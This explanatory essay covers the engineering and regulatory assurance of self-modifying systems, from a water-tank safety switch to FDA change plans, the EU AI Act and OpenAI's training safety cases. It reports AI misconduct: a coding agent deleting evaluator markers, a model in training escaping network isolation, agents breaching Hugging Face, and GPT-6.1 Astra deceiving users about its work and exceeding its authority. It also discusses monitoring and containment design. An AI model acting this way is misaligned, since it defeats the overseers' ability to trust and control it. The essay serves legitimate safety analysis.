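At 50 metres, the highest safe speed is therefore 10 metres per second. During full braking, *D* falls at the rate *v* and *v* falls at the rate 1, so 2*D* and *v*² both fall at the rate 2*v*, and 2*D* − *v*² stays constant until the spacecraft stops. If this difference is positive when braking begins, it remains positive, and the spacecraft never reaches the obstacle.

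A function that marks out a safe region in this way is called a barrier function. Yang, Islam and colleagues use barrier functions to decide when a Simplex switch should act, but these functions can be very hard to find. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) notes that finding them is NP-hard, which means roughly that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The paper also warns that a fallback is unsuitable for Simplex unless its design ensures that it brings the system back before a failure occurs.

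Hobbs and colleagues describe a switch that instead repeatedly simulates the fallback from the system's present state and intervenes if the simulation comes too close to a limit. This can be less cautious than a fixed boundary. If the supply pressure were so low that the inlet could raise the level by only 1 point a second, a switch that took this into account could wait until 84 percent. But the guarantee would then also depend on the pressure sensor, and the longer a simulation is, the more sensitive it becomes to errors in the model.

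Designers also have to decide when the complex controller gets control back. If it did so as soon as the reading fell below 78 percent, it might immediately reopen the inlet, and the constant switching would wear out the valve. A switch can avoid this by keeping the fallback in control until the level drops to, say, 70 percent.

### Requirements that can give way

The limits of 10 and 90 percent are either met or not, but other requirements can be met partly. A system may do more good by partly meeting these than by treating any shortfall as complete failure. During a drought, for example, the households would rather have 6 litres a minute than nothing. RELAX is a language for writing such requirements. It lets engineers describe and quantify how far a system satisfies a requirement that has no sharp boundary, as Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues explain in *A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification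 in Design Exploration for Autonomous Robots* (2017).

Morse and colleagues apply a similar idea at design time, to a robot that cares for someone at home. The robot should move slowly to avoid harmful collisions, but also reach the person quickly when needed and not return to its charger too early. The team combined six speed limits, ten time limits and nine battery margins into 540 possible specifications. They graded each specification from 0 to 1 on each of the three wishes and took the lowest as its overall grade. A verification tool then calculated the highest probability with which a robot obeying each specification could reach the person. Looser limits raise this probability but can lower the grade, so designers can set a minimum probability, such as 0.9, and choose the best-graded specification that achieves it. The probabilities assume the best possible controller, so a real robot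 may do worse.

The rule for combining grades can matter as much as the grades. Suppose the water company has 60 percent of the water it needs and grades each household's supply as the fraction of 10 litres a minute that it receives. If every household gets 6 litres, both the average grade and the lowest grade are 0.6. If 60 percent of households get 10 litres and the rest get none, the average is still 0.6 but the lowest grade is 0. A controller that maximizes the average could choose either plan. Designers therefore have at least as much to specify for a flexible requirement as for a rigid one, including a minimum supply and the conditions under which the controller may reduce it.

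ASys instead addresses how a system can check whether its present configuration still meets its requirements. Engineers build models of a machine while designing it, but the finished machine usually doesn't include them. Hernández Corbato proposes converting them into models that the system itself uses. A metacontroller, a second controller that supervises the first, compares the control system's components with the functions they are supposed to perform and reconfigures them if something fails. In his tests, a mobile robot with a metacontroller overcame failures in its control system in several scenarios. If one of the tank's pumps failed, a metacontroller could identify a second pump that performs the same function and start it.

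This kind of adaptation still depends on design-time work, because the system evaluates configurations using only the model and requirements it was given. If the model wrongly lists the second pump as connected to the tank, the metacontroller will choose that pump without detecting the error. Hernández Corbato also notes that anything engineers add to make a system more likely to survive introduces new ways to fail.

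### Keeping the argument for safety up to date

When a system reconfigures itself, engineers may need to revise the reasons for trusting it. They often set out these reasons in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptable for a stated use. For the tank, the main claim might be that the level stays within its limits. The proof about the switch, a measurement of the fastest pump and a test showing that the valve closes in five seconds would support that claim.

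In *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017), Radu Calinescu and colleagues extend such arguments to systems that adapt in use. Their method, ENTRUST, gathers evidence about the software platform that runs the adaptive controller, the controller's functions and its adaptation decisions. A reusable argument pattern shows how the evidence fits together. Some of the evidence has to be gathered during use, because that is when the controller makes its decisions. They used ENTRUST to engineer self-adaptive systems from different domains and to generate assurance cases for them. This is good evidence that the method is practical, although a complete argument does not by itself make failures rare.

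An up-to-date case could be useful even for the simple switch. Suppose a monthly test shows that the ageing inlet valve now takes seven seconds to close. The threshold should then be 90 − 2 × 8 = 74 percent, so the case no longer supports a switch set at 78 percent. The engineers should decide before release which person or part of the system will have the authority to lower the setting.

Calinescu and colleagues assume that the controlled system and its requirements are both correct. Their method can therefore update the evidence that a requirement is met, but it does not check whether the requirement is the right one.

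### Trusting small guards instead of the AI component

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) make a more general argument for monitors in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They define assurance as justifying a claim that harmful failures will stay below some rate, such as one in a million uses. Since testing alone cannot establish very low rates, engineers also need to understand thoroughly how the system works. They think such understanding is currently infeasible for machine learning, because its internal workings develop from training examples and remain opaque. They conclude that engineers should trust the AI component as little as possible and surround it with simpler systems, some of which can be verified by conventional means.

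The argument is even stronger for a system that modifies itself. Even if researchers fully understood the controller's current program, the next rewrite could make that understanding obsolete, while a guard outside the program would stay the same.

Guards can also make testing more manageable. Suppose the AI component makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 uses, and a guard misses one in 1,000 of those errors. The whole system then fails once in a million uses. Confirming that rate by testing the whole system would take about three million trials without a failure, whereas confirming the component's error rate and the guard's miss rate separately would take about 3,000 each. But the guard's trials must be a fair sample of the errors the component makes. If 1 percent of those errors occur in conditions where the guard cannot detect them, the system fails at least once in 100,000 uses. A rewrite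 could change which errors the component makes, so the guard's measured miss rate might no longer apply. The tank's switch avoids this problem because its proof covers every command that any program could send.

Many guards cannot be as simple as the tank's. Bloomfield and Rushby note that a guard for a self-driving car has to recognize other vehicles, which usually requires machine learning. They suggest several layers, in which simpler or different systems guard those that use AI, ending with guards that engineers can verify by conventional methods. They also accept that some trust in the AI components may be needed, and describe a spectrum from relying entirely on guards to relying entirely on careful training and testing of the AI itself. Extra layers help only to the extent that they fail under different conditions. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the car's main system, for example,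 might also hide the pedestrian from the layer guarding it.

### Limits of run-time checks

A monitor can protect only against hazards that it can measure in time. The water level easily meets this condition, but if a contaminant took a laboratory a day to detect, people would drink the water for a day before any switch could act. The measurement must also be independent of the system being monitored. A switch that used the controller's own estimate of the level would miss the leak that the estimate missed, so it needs a gauge that the controller cannot replace.

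Sifakis and Harel note that tools can generate monitors automatically from some formal requirements, but a monitor couldn't detect a violation of a supply requirement that has no deadline. More broadly, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that fault tolerance depends on well-defined requirements, because a guard can't detect an error without them.

There must also be a safe fallback. Stopping can work for a train but not for an aircraft in flight, for which Hobbs and colleagues give examples such as circling in a safe area. Closing both of the tank's valves is safe for the tank but may not be for a hospital that depends on it. Detecting a hazard accurately cannot keep the system safe if every available action is dangerous.

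The system must also be unable to alter the switch. Sha requires proof that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple controller or the software that connects them, and that the simple controller always runs on time. These conditions matter more when the complex part can edit code. The coding agent, for example, removed the markers that its evaluators relied on. Sha's collaborators planned to put the simple subsystem on a separate chip, so that faults in the operating system could not affect it. For the tank, the switch should also be the only route to the valves, since an intact switch is useless if the controller can bypass it.

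Guards that each work correctly can still produce a bad result together. Sifakis and Harel give the example of four cars that arrive at a four-way stop and each wait for another, as the rules require. The water system could fail in a similar way if the tank fed a second tank further down the hill. When the first tank fell to 22 percent, its switch would close the outlet. The second tank would then drain until its own switch closed its outlet too. Every household would be without water, even though both tanks were within their limits.

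A switch that enforces only the limits would accept the safe but useless controller that keeps every valve shut. To protect the water supply, designers need a fallback that can deliver water, such as the controller's first program, which engineers checked before release. The switch could return to that program whenever a household waited more than 5 seconds. This would ensure roughly the first program's level of service, but not the improvements that designers wanted from letting the controller rewrite itself. The switch would also act only after someone had waited too long, and the fallback could not undo that delay. In Sha's sorting example, by contrast, the slow program can redo the whole job and still produce a correct list.

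## What certifiers and AI developers accept for systems that change

Before a water company could sell a controller that rewrites itself, someone outside its engineering team would have to accept the evidence that it works. Regulators and AI companies already make decisions like this, mostly about systems whose changes people choose and make. They differ in how much they decide before the first version goes into use and how much they leave until each change is made.

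### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. Makers have traditionally needed a separate authorisation for each significant change, which works poorly for software they retrain whenever new data arrive. Foley's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains the alternative, a predetermined change control plan, which lets the maker get future changes approved in advance. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2024) expects such plans to be especially useful for devices designed to evolve.

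FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the changes the maker intends, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The agency reviews the plan together with the device. The maker can then install any change the plan describes without another submission. If the water controller were a medical device, its plan might read as follows:

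- Planned change: every three months, the maker will refit the forecast of demand to recent data. The inputs, outputs and valve commands will stay the same.
- Method: the maker will freeze the new program, test it on 2,995 newly drawn simulated days and install it only if it fails on none of them.
- Impact: a forecast fitted to summer data might underestimate demand in winter, so at least a quarter of the test days will be winter days.

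Adding a second reservoir would fall outside this plan. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the guidance includes a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new submission and covers labelling and quality-system duties. Caption Guidance, an early example of a device with a plan, is software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020.

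This arrangement resembles the induction argument with a fixed checker, since the FDA approves a family of changes and a test for admitting them, and never sees most of the resulting programs. But the test usually provides statistical evidence rather than a proof, and the maker runs it. The quality-system duties matter because the guarantee depends on the maker following the plan.

The version that each update is compared with also matters. Suppose a device's first version detects 95 percent of cases of a disease, and its plan allows any update whose detection rate is at most 1 percentage point below the previous version's. Ten updates could all pass and leave a device that detects 85 percent of cases. If the plan instead compared every update with the first version, the rate could not fall below 94 percent, barring test errors.

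### European rules on learning and human authority

The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system keeps learning in use, changes to it and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

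A provider cannot list what a learning system will learn, so it is unclear what determining a change in advance means for such a system. The provider could state limits on the results, for example that the error in the demand forecast will stay below 10 percent, which would be an outcome requirement. But it could also write a description so broad that it covered almost anything, and the assessment would then reveal little about the system a year later. Article 15(4) more specifically requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation.

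According to Tan, a 2024 concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sorts AI applications into those that assist a person and those that work with one as a team. It divides each category further by what the system does and how much authority the person keeps. This classification helps decide who can override a system, but it does not limit how the system could change, so a self-modifying application would also need a rule about which changes are permitted.

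### AI that helps build AI

AI developers have a harder version of the problem because the systems they are changing do some of the development work. Aviation has a process for qualifying software tools that help people produce other software. Tan reports that the level of qualification a tool needs depends on how it could affect the software's development and how critical that software is. An AI system that writes part of its successor is such a tool, but there is no obvious limit to how it could affect the successor.

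OpenAI uses AI at several points in developing new models. Its guidelines recommend using agents to find and repair faulty training environments. It also has teams of its strongest models try to escape from the isolated computers it uses for training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) adds that automated investigators examine suspicious activity and the company expects models to soon do most of its security work.

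OpenAI nevertheless says that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement, in which AI would drive the development of later generations on its own, "is not happening today". In the same September statement, reported in The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), it added that nobody should pursue this until it can be done safely. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that the company also said any decision to proceed must depend on people's ability to keep control and on informed democratic choices. OpenAI's denial covers only full autonomy, so AI systems could already be doing a large share of the work while people choose what to build.

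An AI used to check another AI may make the same mistakes. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models whose errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was high among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If a model inspecting a training environment tends to miss the same loopholes as the other tools people use, adding it improves the check less than its accuracy would suggest.

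OpenAI has tracked self-improvement as a separate risk since at least April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a system that reaches "High" capability in a tracked category, and also during development for one that reaches "Critical". The second requirement addresses danger at design time, since a model in training writes and runs code and can do harm before anyone has decided to release it.

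### What OpenAI wants shown before training continues

This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The following month, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it ran smaller ones to gather more evidence that models act as people intend.

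OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, turns this into a general rule. It holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which is an assurance case whose claim is safety. The guidelines cover three kinds of safeguard:

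- Alignment training. Developers should review the training data and adjust the automatic graders so that models do not earn rewards for cheating. They should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested.
- Containment. Developers should isolate models from other systems, attack this isolation repeatedly to find gaps, and store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter later.
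- Monitoring. Developers should watch runs as they happen. If nobody responds to a priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the automatic graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good could learn to hide its intentions, and monitors would then lose one of their best sources of evidence. The guidelines here restrict training so that later monitoring stays useful.

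In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, 卜 describes in detail how a safety case would be reviewed. A colleague writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and independently estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the training run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company should be ready to pause every run that relies on the case.

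Vetoes help only to the extent that the reviewers notice different things. If three reviewers each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a serious flaw, all three would miss it 12.5 percent of the time. But the reviewers read the same documents and work for the same company, so the real figure could be considerably higher. The dissenting report is probably the more valuable safeguard, because it gives someone the job of finding what the others missed.

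The automatic pause has a sensible default, since training stops if people do nothing. How much it helps depends on speed. According to Help Net Security, in August OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity. An agent making one request a second could make 3,600 in that hour. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further output from research models within 35 seconds of an order to stop. The control is part of the equipment that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no off switch of its own. The tank's switch has the same advantage, though 35 seconds would be too slow for the tank.

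OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. In 2024, Anthropic thought it was probably infeasible to mathematically guarantee the real-world safety of an AI system. It still wanted a clear argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

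Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). A comparison with their practice supports these doubts. Nobody understands a large language model as thoroughly as Bloomfield and Rushby require for very low failure rates. Much of what OpenAI describes corresponds to what Bloomfield and Rushby call fault tolerance, which corrects errors before they cause a failure, and resilience, which limits and repairs the damage from a failure. They consider resilience appropriate for new technologies where people can accept some learning by doing, but not directly applicable where a failure would be irreversible.

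thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, praises the guidelines but does not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is their reliance on enumerating risks, since the list may be incomplete. He would also count an attempt at misconduct as an incident even if something prevented it. This seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence about the model, whereas the block is evidence only about the barrier.

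The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. They would therefore not cover an agent that rewrote its own tools or instructions after OpenAI had finished training it.

### A model that failed its tests before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not yet know how far it can trust the model. The model gets more access at each later stage, so its alignment matters more.

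GPT-6.1 Astra did not complete this sequence. OpenAI had planned to release it as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the release in September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons in a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users honestly what it had and hadn't done. It also tended to exceed its authority, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

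This is a reasonably clear case of a developer checking requirements before release and acting on the result. Both requirements can be stated as things the model must never do. The older model stayed available while the new one failed, much as a rejected rewrite leaves the old controller running. The decision also set the company back in its competition to release better models.

It is weaker evidence that the tests would stop every bad model. OpenAI's account compares the new model with its predecessor, so it does not show what level of deception would have been acceptable. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The decision might have been harder if the model had deceived people about as often as its predecessor but been much more useful.

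OpenAI also hopes to train future models from the same base model, which is sensible if the faults came from the later training. But if the company trained many candidates from that base and released the first to pass the same tests, that candidate might have passed by luck. An error budget therefore has to count failed attempts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier episode in which evaluations before release missed failures in a model trained for long tasks. Staff saw the failures during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new evaluations, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. OpenAI could discover these failures because it first released the model to a few people, but this approach works only if people can recover from the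 failures they discover.

Isolation has also failed. On 20 September, according to IT之家, a model in training used a misconfigured service to get limited internet access from a network that was supposed to be isolated. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. A safety case written a week earlier might have cited the network's isolation as evidence, and every conclusion that relied on it would have needed review.

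### Outside assessors and limits on capability

All the reviewers above work for the developer. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these organisations can access unreleased models, source code and training data, depending on what each evaluation needs. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. The agreements came as California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

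Apollo's task is especially similar to checking a safety case. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes a team of six who will spend four months assessing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi thinks the assessors are well chosen but points out that Altman had promised them the same access as employees, which this arrangement does not provide. If OpenAI trains several new versions during those four months, each finding will need an argument for why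 it still applies.

OpenAI has since proposed common standards for the industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before a model crossed each set level of capability. For the first level, they would mainly have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this.

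To locate these levels, OpenAI favours perplexity combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a text has *N* pieces and the model gave the *i*th piece a probability of *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ ).

A model that gave every piece a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, and better predictions lower the score. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning.

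This second weakness is serious for self-modifying systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved by rewriting the code around a frozen language model, so the model's perplexity stayed the same. An agent could therefore improve itself a great deal without approaching a limit based on perplexity, and the other evaluations would have to detect the improvement.

### Where an open-ended self-modifier would fit

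The main difference between these arrangements is what each settles before a change arrives.

| Arrangement | Settled in advance | Who accepts a change | Response to an unplanned change |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA change control plan | The types of change and the method for testing them | The maker, following the plan | May need a new submission |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The changes described in the first assessment | The provider, within that description | New assessment if the change is substantial |
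| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | The capability levels that require safeguards | OpenAI | More safeguards if the system reaches a higher level |
| OpenAI's training guidelines | The topics a safety case covers and who may veto a run | Senior leaders | Pause if the change may invalidate the case |

The FDA's plans and the EU's documented changes limit how a system may change. The Preparedness Framework leaves the changes open and sets the capability levels that bring extra duties, though people must still judge whether safeguards are sufficient. The training guidelines rely most on judgement, because they specify the questions and who answers them but not which answers are good enough. Relying more on judgement lets a developer respond to new kinds of model, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the developer kept to its standard.

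A self-modifying system could fit a change control plan if its designers can describe the limits of its changes. The water controller could qualify at level one, where it only combines existing actions into new schedules, and perhaps at level two, if the plan restricts the new actions it may define. At level three, it could replace the procedure for testing its successors, and the plan would then no longer describe how the controller accepts changes. The designers would therefore have to prevent the controller from changing the testing procedure.

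Designers might do better to specify a barrier than the programs behind it. A plan could permit any control program that passes a water-supply test, as long as the verified switch stays between the program and the valves. A regulator would then review the switch, the test and the assumptions about the tank. This would give the controller much more freedom than a list of permitted schedules. The approach would suit a tank better than a general assistant, because nobody can define a comparable switch for an assistant.

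Under OpenAI's guidelines, a system that trains its own general-purpose successors would have to stop for human review at every training run. If each review took a week, the system could produce at most 52 successors a year. OpenAI could speed this up by delegating the reviews to AI, but people would then need evidence that the reviewing system doesn't share the blind spots of the system it reviews, and they would need new evidence whenever either system changed.
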